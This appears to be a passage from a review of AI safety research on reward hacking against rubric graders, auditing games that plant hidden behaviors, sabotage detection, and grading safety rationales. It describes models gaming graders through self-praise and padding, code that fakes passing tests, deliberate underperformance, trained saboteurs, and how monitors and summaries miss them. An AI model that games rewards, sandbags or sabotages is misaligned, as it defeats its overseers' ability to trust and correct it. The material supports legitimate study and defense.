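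*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to identifying a cause by changing one part of the training at a time. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't make them more appropriate to the question, so length alone wasn't the cause. Changing the criteria's weights didn't help either. A penalty for drifting from the original model helped only by stopping the model from learning. Training a model to imitate example answers from the same data raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, so the data wasn't the cause. The harm appeared only when the training used a reward that added up separate criteria.

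That study's remedy is to group the criteria and combine them into a protocol that the grader applies as a whole. Under the same length limit, models trained this way won 83% of decided blind comparisons in medicine and 79% in science against models trained on added-up criteria. Having the grader consider the original criteria together worked nearly as well in medicine. In science, the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full method. The extra work of rewriting the rubrics is therefore needed, at least for technical subjects.

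### Planting a weakness in the grader

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins or which of the grader's biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias. Their training reward was a normal grader's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. They tried four features on each of two task sets, one about health and one about following instructions.

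The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. For example, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones early in training, and the model took over 450 steps to exploit it. This pattern is only suggestive because it rests on six runs.

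Training with the bonus for self-praise could severely damage the model. It lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while normal training raised it to 47.4. A general chatbot benchmark could miss such harm. One model that learned to praise itself became worse at following instructions, yet its score on Arena-Hard, which compares chatbot answers, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without knowing which bias they planted. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and searches for the step where the change began. It found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. General coding agents also found exploitation in all six, but their estimates were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that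 looked at each step separately missed three of the six. Detecting exploitation outside the laboratory is probably harder, because real graders have many biases at once.

### Stopping early or dropping criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns to satisfy rubrics it can't see. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so it would have been a good signal to stop training. But it can't detect a gap in the rubric. With the strong grader, the likelihood kept rising to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

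Another approach is to make the reward less predictable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of the rubric at each training step. When all weights are positive, the reward becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays in and 0 if it drops out. The model writes 16 answers to each question and learns from how each compares with the rest, so all 16 face the same criteria.

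On average, dropping criteria doesn't change which answers come out ahead, but it adds noise. If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is how far an answer differs from its group's average on criterion $k$, the variance of its lead is approximately

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other on four criteria with a weight of 1 each. The variance is $16f(1-f)$ for the first and $4f(1-f)$ for the second. A trick that satisfies a single criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broad improvement. The researchers treat this as motivation for the method, not as a proven explanation of its effects.

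Three Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their progress on separate benchmarks. The table shows the average score Sonnet gave late in training, when the models were already exploiting the grader. The middle column shows ordinary training, and the last column shows the better result from two dropout rates, about 30% and 50%.

| Model size and subject | All criteria | With dropout |
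|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Its peak without dropout was 67.5, above its average of 57.4 late in training with dropout. A developer who can tell when to stop training would therefore gain more from stopping then than from using dropout.

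The medical gains may also be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than the 23.2 scored without dropout. The gains in science are larger and more convincing.

Dropout is cheap because it requires no extra calls to the grader, whereas the stronger judge costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per word processed. But dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score by half a point. Near-duplicate criteria also make dropout less effective. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together appeared to improve on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from the repeated setting, where the other pair of runs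 shows a 1.1-point decline.

The researchers also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the current answers. This did worse than ordinary training (27.0 against 28.2), perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Language models now write many of the rubrics that developers use in training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question requires a single percentage for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that ivermectin has no effect. An answer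 of 0.0% then scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the evidence gives no such number scored 36.

The benchmark has 169 such questions, each with a certificate that lists which claims the evidence supports. Eleven models wrote rubrics without seeing the certificates. An attacker model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, and a grader scored that answer alongside an honest one. The rubric failed if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and a third model found that the attacker's answer violated the certificate.

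On the main set of 150 questions, between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed. The researchers also selected 45 questions on which earlier rubrics had often failed. On these, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics that followed the certificates never failed. So a safe rubric is possible for these questions, but writing it relied on the same certificates that define a failure, and someone writing a rubric for a new question wouldn't have a certificate.

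Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence takes almost no effort and may help. Failures on the 45 hard questions fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the change for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

The absolute rates depend heavily on which model checks the certificates. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, the failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a model in training normally can't. Such a model might therefore take a long time to find the same weakness, or never find it.

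### Repairing the rubric

Developers can also run such attacks themselves and repair the rubric before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. If the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method has three steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect.
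2. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and harmful.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect, and further checks confirm that the bad answer now loses points and the other valid criteria remain.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best existing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. The rubrics stayed short, so the improvement didn't come from adding many criteria.

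The researchers then trained three small models with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark was 28.9% before training, 32.4% with the next-best rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. The repaired rubrics improved training somewhat, but these results don't directly measure whether exploitation fell.

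A round that changes the rubric requires at least six model calls. The developer refines each question's rubric only once, before training, and can stop after three rounds without a change. A more basic limit is that the judge must recognize the defect. If it confirms a defect that doesn't exist, the revised rubric may penalize good answers.

Other methods change the reward during training, when the ways the model exploits it are visible. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write long research reports and updates the grading criteria as the model's behavior changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to find flaws that highly scored answers share, then adds penalties for them. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision objective and compares this with giving more weight to avoidance criteria, and with adding two general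 criteria, that every part of an answer is necessary and that every claim is correct.

When the final answer is checkable, a developer can also withhold the rubric reward from wrong answers. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this for questions about long documents. When wrong answers could earn the rubric reward, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, because the model could collect points by listing likely names from the documents. Withholding rewards for wrong verdicts works the same way in critique training, but many audit reports have no final answer to check.

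### From answers to critiques and reports

The main experiments in this section graded ordinary answers rather than critiques, safety rationales or audit reports, so applying their results to those texts requires some argument.

A model trained to write critiques or explanations will probably also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, and the problem may well be worse than in medicine and science. The common mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found had little to do with either subject. For example, a grader could give credit for "identifies the bug and explains what triggers it" after finding only one of the two. Graders also contradict themselves more often on hard comparisons than on chatbot answers, which gives the model more mistakes to exploit.

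Models trained against the grader should learn to pad too, since rewarding recall has already led a critic to write more points while its verdicts got worse. Some rewards for reviews also include checks that almost any text can pass. *ProReviewer* (2026) trains a model to review scientific papers, and one part of its reward gives equal credit for a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. The reward relies on separate scores for technical depth and for grounding in the reviewed paper to distinguish a good review from an empty one.

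But training with rubric rewards doesn't always lead to padding. *ActReview* (2026) also trains a reviewer this way, and its reviews made 1.24 claims per task, close to the 1.37 in the reference reviews. Untrained models often made two or more. The rubric takes the candidate reviews into account, which may help prevent padding. However, a normal number of claims doesn't show that the claims are true.

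Judges without a rubric are less certain to notice a decline in critiques than in medical answers. Frontier models know enough medicine to spot many false medical claims, but to spot a false claim in a critique of a large program, they may have to read or run the code. If they don't, they could prefer the longer critique with or without the rubric, and the disagreement between the two kinds of judge that revealed the problem in medicine would disappear. Human raters might not notice either, since Goldberg and colleagues found that people gave padded reviews higher scores.

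The remedies also need testing. The rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* had about 27 to 30 criteria on average, and the method always keeps at least three. A rubric for a critique may have only one to five, as in EnGRICH, which leaves few to drop. One criterion may also matter far more than the rest. If the method drops the criterion for finding a serious security hole half the time, critiques that miss the hole will often score as well as those that find it. Developers could always keep that criterion, but then the model would again have a fixed target.

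Attack and repair suits short rubrics better than long ones, since the rubrics in one *Rubric Armor* test had four or five criteria. It should work for claims a judge can check directly, such as that a program crashes on empty input. It is less promising for claims about whether an experiment supports its conclusion, which even the best graders often misjudge.

The mix of rewards also matters for audit reports. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, bases half the reward on the rubric, a fifth on citation quality, a fifth on format and a tenth on using search tools. Checking each claim against its cited source would also help in audit reports. Rewards for format and search are riskier, because an auditor can earn them without finding anything.

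The failure that Qin and colleagues found is the most directly relevant to safety rationales and audit reports, because people writing these documents often have to conclude that the evidence doesn't settle a question. A rubric that gives points for a clear verdict would penalize that conclusion and reward a confident guess. The problem should carry over to these documents because it comes from what the rubric rewards, whatever the model is writing. How often it would occur is unknown, especially since the measured rate for ordinary answers more than doubled when only the checker changed.

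## How can an audit report be graded?

In a real audit, nobody has a complete list of the model's faults, so an auditor who reports no problems may have missed some. Researchers therefore test auditors on models with a planted fault, because they then know what a good report should contain.

Two clean reports can differ in value even if their wording is identical, because the value of a clean report depends on how often the auditor finds faults that exist. Suppose 20% of models have a serious hidden fault, and auditors never report one that isn't there. If an auditor finds 90% of these faults, a model with a clean report has about a 2% chance of being faulty. If the auditor finds only 20% of them, the chance is about 17%, so the reader has learned almost nothing.

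### How an auditing game works

An auditing game has two teams. One trains a model to have a particular problem, such as a hidden goal, and the other investigates the model without knowing what the problem is. The investigators can write any report they like, but as with a bug planted in code, the grader only has to decide whether the report describes the planted problem.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in 2025 to test audits. Their model had a hidden goal of gaming its training reward, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered it.

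Detection rates are hard to measure with human teams, because auditors can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors had to work out which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. With only one team of auditors, the researchers couldn't estimate how often such an audit would succeed. Several methods looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming, so they consider this weak evidence that the methods would have worked during it.

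### Anthropic's auditing agents

Language models can play the same game many times because each run can start with no memory of earlier ones. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, Anthropic tested three agents that audit other models.

The investigator agent can chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It found the hidden goal from the original game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, just four would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The copies therefore probably often missed the goal together, or the combining step lost some correct findings. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rates on other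 models may be lower.

A second agent builds tests for a behavior that a researcher names, such as flattering users. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behavior from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviors. The agent's task is easier than the investigator's because it knows what to look for.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything concerning. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though with so few behaviors the true rate could be from about 40% to 89%. It also produced many possibly concerning transcripts that a person had to review. The score doesn't account for the time spent on that review, so an agent could raise its score just by passing on more transcripts.

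### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test in February 2026, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another is to respond to an impossible coding problem with code that returns the expected test results, and to present it as a complete solution.

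The researchers trained four models to show each behavior. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, KTO, also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a model and then lists ten guesses about that model's hidden behavior. The run succeeds if a model grader decides that at least one guess matches the actual behavior. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

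| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes openings that the target's answers must start with | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
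| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Later tools have done better on the models trained on documents, which were already the easier ones to audit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of the honesty tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviors in these models, compared with 42% to 44% without it.

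### Evidence that never reaches the report

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator find more behaviors. The researchers give three reasons.

Investigators underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could have the target continue a passage, they never tried it. The helper model solved this by writing many different passages and running them all.

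Some tools also distracted investigators. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries questioned the target only about a third as often. With Petri, their success at recognizing a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, but their success with a model that defers to users who are wrong rose from 17 of 64 to 41. The honesty tool misled investigators because the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

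Finally, investigators misread evidence. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

Evidence can also disappear when an auditor summarizes it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, a result that coin flips would produce 3% of the time.

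Petri's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but these notes got lost among thousands of others, many about unrelated bad behavior. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior. Anyone grading only the final report would have concluded that Petri's search had failed. Grading the transcripts and the report separately would show that the search had worked and the problem was in the summary.

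### What ten guesses do to the score

An investigator is much more likely to succeed with ten guesses than with one. If each guess has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

At $p = 0.1$, this is 65%. An auditor who is wrong nine times out of ten would therefore pass most of the time.

Real guesses aren't independent. If ten guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, are all variations on one idea, the chance that at least one is right stays close to 10%. If they are ten different ideas and only one can be right, their chances add up to 100%. The score therefore rewards an investigator for spreading its guesses widely, even when the evidence points to one answer.

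AuditBench's list of behaviors is also public. An investigator that knew the list could name ten of the 14 behaviors without examining the model and succeed 71% of the time, a higher rate than with the best tool in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't receive the list, but future models may have seen it in training.

Ten guesses may be acceptable when readers can easily check them all. Otherwise, the investigator could rank its guesses, and the researchers could report how often the first is right as well as how often any of the ten is.

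### Clean models and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so investigators lose nothing by claiming that every model has one. Fair grading also requires including models with no planted behavior and penalizing investigators who claim they have one.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) included such controls in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, although their auditors examined research projects instead of models. One researcher produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, with AI help and up to 90 minutes per audit. In each audit, they estimated the chance that the project contained sabotage and made up to five guesses about how the researcher had done it.

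Auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects (55%), but also in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones (35%). Much of their apparent success at catching sabotage was therefore general suspicion. Given one sabotaged project and one honest one, they would be more suspicious of the sabotaged one only about 59% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

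False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If the same rates held and 1% of projects contained sabotage, only 1.6% of flagged audits would be of sabotaged projects. If 10% of projects contained sabotage, 15% would be.

Suppose two auditors each examine ten models with a planted behavior and ten clean models. Ann accuses all twenty and correctly names seven of the planted behaviors. Ben correctly names five and accuses one clean model. Ann wins if only discoveries count. If each discovery earns 1 point and each accusation of a clean model loses $c$ points, Ann scores $7 - 10c$ and Ben scores $5 - c$, so Ben wins whenever $c$ is above $2/9$. The right value of $c$ depends on what happens after an accusation. It might be low if a colleague spends an hour checking, and high if the company delays a release.

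Clean models should also resemble the planted ones in every other way. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, the benign models had also been through special training, and they misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial Claude models. The researchers say that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial ones, an auditor could have identified all three saboteurs from misbehavior scores alone. The auditor could then have succeeded just by spotting which models had been through special training.

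### Partial credit and unplanted findings

Audit reports are often partly right. An auditor might notice that a model favors some users but not that those users are Anthropic researchers. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit if the auditor described a planted flaw precisely enough that the proposed fix would resolve it, and half credit for an incomplete diagnosis. People averaged 17.4% when only full diagnoses counted and 21.9% when incomplete ones earned half credit.

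Giving half credit for partial diagnoses can change which auditor ranks higher. With half credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 32.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.8%, but Sol led 27.3% to 25.8% when only full diagnoses counted. These gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 outscored both models, as well as people, under either rule.

Each flaw needs its own score, because an auditor who finds one may miss others that matter just as much. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one of the three major flaws and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two. The verdict also needs its own score, because an auditor in another project correctly identified the major flaw but still put the chance of sabotage below 50%.

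A correct diagnosis earned credit even if the auditor had little confidence in it and also listed several wrong ones. Someone acting on that report wouldn't know which fix to apply. Combining reports creates the same problem. Taking the best diagnosis of each flaw from all the human audits of a project raised the average score from 21.9% to 47.0%, but this assumes that someone can tell which diagnoses are right.

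Auditors also find real problems that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an investigator might describe one accurately and still fail. In the sabotage game, the researcher noticed that a benign model had given a clearly false report when asked to monitor another system. That finding was true and important, but concluding that the model was a saboteur would have been wrong. A grader should therefore judge separately whether the behavior is real and whether the auditor's explanation for it is right.

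The three labels that *SWE-PRBench* uses for code-review comments would suit audit findings: confirmed, plausible but unlisted, and fabricated. Unlisted findings are hard to check. Shenoy and colleagues note that some of their auditors' wrong guesses may have been useful fixes for unrelated bugs. Checking this would have required rerunning the experiments with every proposed fix.

Checking claims about a model's behavior should be easier. If an auditor claims that a model invents citations, the grader can ask the model for sources on 50 subjects and count how many are made up. Anthropic's second agent already builds tests like this, so it could check unlisted findings as well as planted ones. It would be least reliable for subtle or rare behaviors, where most of its failures occurred.

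### Grading how the auditor worked

Researchers can also grade an auditor's conduct, which is possible in a real audit because it doesn't require a planted fault. A report that finds no problems is more convincing if the auditor gave the model a realistic opportunity to misbehave.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues graded conduct in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026). In their Petri audits, an auditor model receives a short instruction, such as to test whether the target will support the destructive plans of a user in a manic episode. The auditor then plays the user and simulates everything else the target sees.

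Model graders scored how well the auditor followed its instruction. An auditor that set up a good test could get full marks even if the target behaved perfectly. The auditor lost marks for skipping part of the test, or for hinting at a behavior that the target was supposed to show unprompted.

In a separate analysis, two graders rated eight aspects of the auditor's conduct, including how detailed the scenario was and how much pressure the auditor applied. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of the 893 transcripts, most of them about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. When only one grader gave a rating, the researchers used it alone.

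Many of the ratings on these subjects therefore come from GPT-5.6 Sol alone. If it grades more generously than Opus 5, those audits will look better than they should. Someone who used only Opus 5 would have no ratings for 14% of the audits, including many on subjects where a missed fault could do the most harm. So a conduct score should come with a list of the audits the grader refused to rate.

There is also little evidence that the conduct scores are accurate, because no human rated how well the auditors followed their instructions. One researcher did rate 65 transcripts for a different quality, whether the target said it was being tested. Opus 5's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.82 when it scored that quality alone, and at 0.76 when it scored about forty qualities at once. But the researcher had seen the graders' scores and reasons, without knowing which model gave them, and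 this may have increased the agreement.

How an audit is run affects what it finds. Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic by having a copy of the target criticize each of the auditor's moves before the auditor made it. In one test, the target was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt openly described the market, the user bluntly asked for MDMA, and every target refused. In the more realistic version, the system prompt resembled ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a normal customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then returned a ranked list of sellers and objected only a turn later. A clean report from the ordinary audit would not have revealed this behavior.

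But making an audit more realistic can make it follow its instructions less closely. GPT-5.5's audits scored 0.88 out of 1 for following instructions before the change and 0.73 after it, and a few never reached the behavior they were supposed to test. A grader that scored only realism would have counted these audits as improvements.

Researchers could validate conduct scores in auditing games by checking whether auditors with higher scores find more planted behaviors. Ahlqvist and colleagues couldn't check this because their targets had no planted behaviors.

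### Do planted behaviors resemble natural ones?

A detection rate from an auditing game is useful for judging real audits only if planted behaviors are about as hard to find as natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviors may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behavior can leave the kind of internal traces described earlier. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained were also easy to detect in one respect, since they had no training in hiding what they did.

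Some planted behaviors may instead be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models that learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before they were trained against confessing, and on about 2% after the stronger form of that training. A model that learned to flatter by accident has usually had no such training, and an auditor might notice the flattery in ordinary conversation.

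AuditBench also shows how much the planting method matters, even for the same 14 behaviors. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker method for preventing confessions, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with the stronger method. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat alone, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Developers who test their tools only on the easier group could therefore choose one that makes their audits worse.

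Auditing agents find problems that nobody planted. Anthropic's third agent found several in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many others it missed, so these findings can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

Some natural faults might not be visible in any single transcript. For example, a model that deliberately does slightly worse work could make each failure look like an honest mistake. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which their automated agents haven't yet done effectively.

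Companies could get some evidence about natural faults by comparing old audit reports with problems that were discovered after release. This would show how many of the known problems the auditors had caught. It would overestimate their detection rate if the faults auditors miss are also the ones users are least likely to notice.

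## How can a safety rationale be graded when no outcome is available?

Graders often can't check a safety rationale against later events. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, nobody learns whether the user meant harm. If a company releases a model and nothing goes wrong, its argument for the release may still have been bad. In such cases, graders have to judge the argument itself. A short rationale for one decision has few enough parts to grade one by one. A safety case, which argues that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use, has many more, and one weak part can invalidate the whole argument.

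### Grading a short reason in parts

Suppose a user posts a photo of a bottle of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, with the caption "Two left, $30 each." Clause 4 of the platform's policy bans pictures of self-harm, and clause 9 bans drug sales. A safety classifier, a model that labels content as allowed or banned, removes the post. Although no person appears in the photo, the classifier's rationale is that clause 4 applies because the photo shows an opioid bottle and a person swallowing pills to hurt themselves.

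| Part | How to grade it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Compare it with the decision of people who know the policy | Right |
| Clause | Check whether it is one of the clauses that apply | Wrong, since only clause 9 applies |
| Facts | Check each one against the post | One of two is true |
| Link | Assume the facts are true, and ask whether the clause would then require the verdict | Sound |

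Grading the link as if the facts were true keeps one mistake from counting twice. If a post breaks several clauses, the grader should accept a rationale that cites any of them.

A grader who checked only the verdict would give this reason full marks. But a platform acting on it might send the seller a helpline number instead of closing the account. The seller could also appeal and correctly point out that the photo shows no self-harm. Even a reason that passes all four checks may not be what led to the classifier's verdict, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

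### Right verdicts on memes, wrong reasons

In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether memes are harmful, and graded the models' reasons separately from their verdicts. A language model split each rationale into individual visual claims, and a verifier checked each claim against the image. The fact score is the share of claims that the image supports.

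For rationales with no visual errors, a judge then compared the harm that the model alleged with the dataset's annotation, such as which group the meme attacks. The attribution score combines three error rates:

$$\text{attribution score} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(H_{\text{over}} + H_{\text{under}} + H_{\text{mis}}\right)$$

$H_{\text{over}}$ covers harmless memes that the model flagged for a nonexistent harm, $H_{\text{under}}$ covers harmful memes that it cleared without recognizing the harm, and $H_{\text{mis}}$ covers harmful memes that it flagged correctly but for the wrong reason.

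The table shows results for one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on PrideMM, a set of memes about LGBTQ+ topics. Thyme lets the model crop and rotate the image while it reasons. TCG-RL, the researchers' training method, rewards such tool use only when it makes the visual facts more accurate.

| Method | Verdicts right | Fact score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text only | 60.2% | 75.7 | 72.7 |
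| Thyme | 74.6% | 77.5 | 65.3 |
| TCG-RL | 76.8% | 95.8 | 78.5 |

Thyme made verdicts much more accurate but attributions worse, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would have missed the decline. Increasing model size also had mixed results. On all four datasets, with reasoning in text only, a version with 32 billion parameters had better attribution scores than the smaller one but slightly worse fact scores. Models usually recognized what was in an image, but made more mistakes about the properties of things and the relations between them, which often determine whether a meme is an attack.

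The attribution score is harder to interpret than the fact score. Two of its three error rates count wrong verdicts, so a low score can come from wrong verdicts rather than from right verdicts with wrong reasons. Clearing a harmless meme for a bad reason doesn't count as an error. Each method's attribution score also covers only its own rationales without visual errors, so the methods were graded on different sets of memes.

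TCG-RL's high fact score also calls for some caution. The training reward uses the same kind of fact check as the test, and the score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by mentioning fewer facts. The trained model's rationales were more concise. That may make them better, but the score doesn't measure whether they left out anything important.

### What people make of these reasons

It is easier to check whether a rationale fits its verdict than whether the rationale is true. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) introduces a model that flags AI-made videos and explains why. Annotators judged 89% of its rationales consistent with its verdicts and gave them an average of 3.9 out of 5 for quality. Consistency doesn't make a rationale true, since a rationale can be consistent with a wrong verdict. Low ratings mostly went to rationales about subtle textures that people could hardly see, so those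 ratings may partly reflect the limits of the annotators' eyesight.

*RealGuard* (2026) automates the consistency check by asking an evaluator to infer the verdict mainly from the rationale. In one example, a user asked whether "digoxen" is fatal, apparently meaning the heart drug digoxin. The classifier wrongly labeled the AI's answer harmless and explained that the answer contained no harmful content. An evaluator could easily recover the label from that explanation, because it restates the label without giving a reason. *HateXScore* (2026), a set of metrics for hate-speech explanations in English, Chinese and Korean, also grades a model's justification for its own prediction, so its scores should be reported with a measure of accuracy.

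People don't clearly prefer human-written justifications to a model's. In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), three experts rated justifications for labeling videos as sexist or not, without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written them. One expert rated the human ones significantly higher for relevance. The other two slightly favored Claude's, but those differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the two are of comparable quality, but three raters who disagreed are weak evidence of that.

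Annotators can cover more material by choosing between two explanations side by side. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), three annotators each judged the same 1,200 pairs of safety explanations and picked the better one in each pair. But an overall choice doesn't show whether the preferred explanation had better facts or a better link to the policy.

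Annotators may also disagree about the reasons. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares ways of scoring explanations of hate-speech labels. Two scores based on yes-or-no labels correlated at only 0.35 and 0.65 with a score based on graded labels, so forcing annotators into a single answer can change which explanation scores best.

Replacing people with model graders adds another source of error. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, a legal expert's judgments of whether a rationale was sufficient stayed stable across rationales, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

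### How a safety case works

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a particular use of a system carries acceptable risk. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to explain this. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues agree that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but list open questions about how to write and use them.

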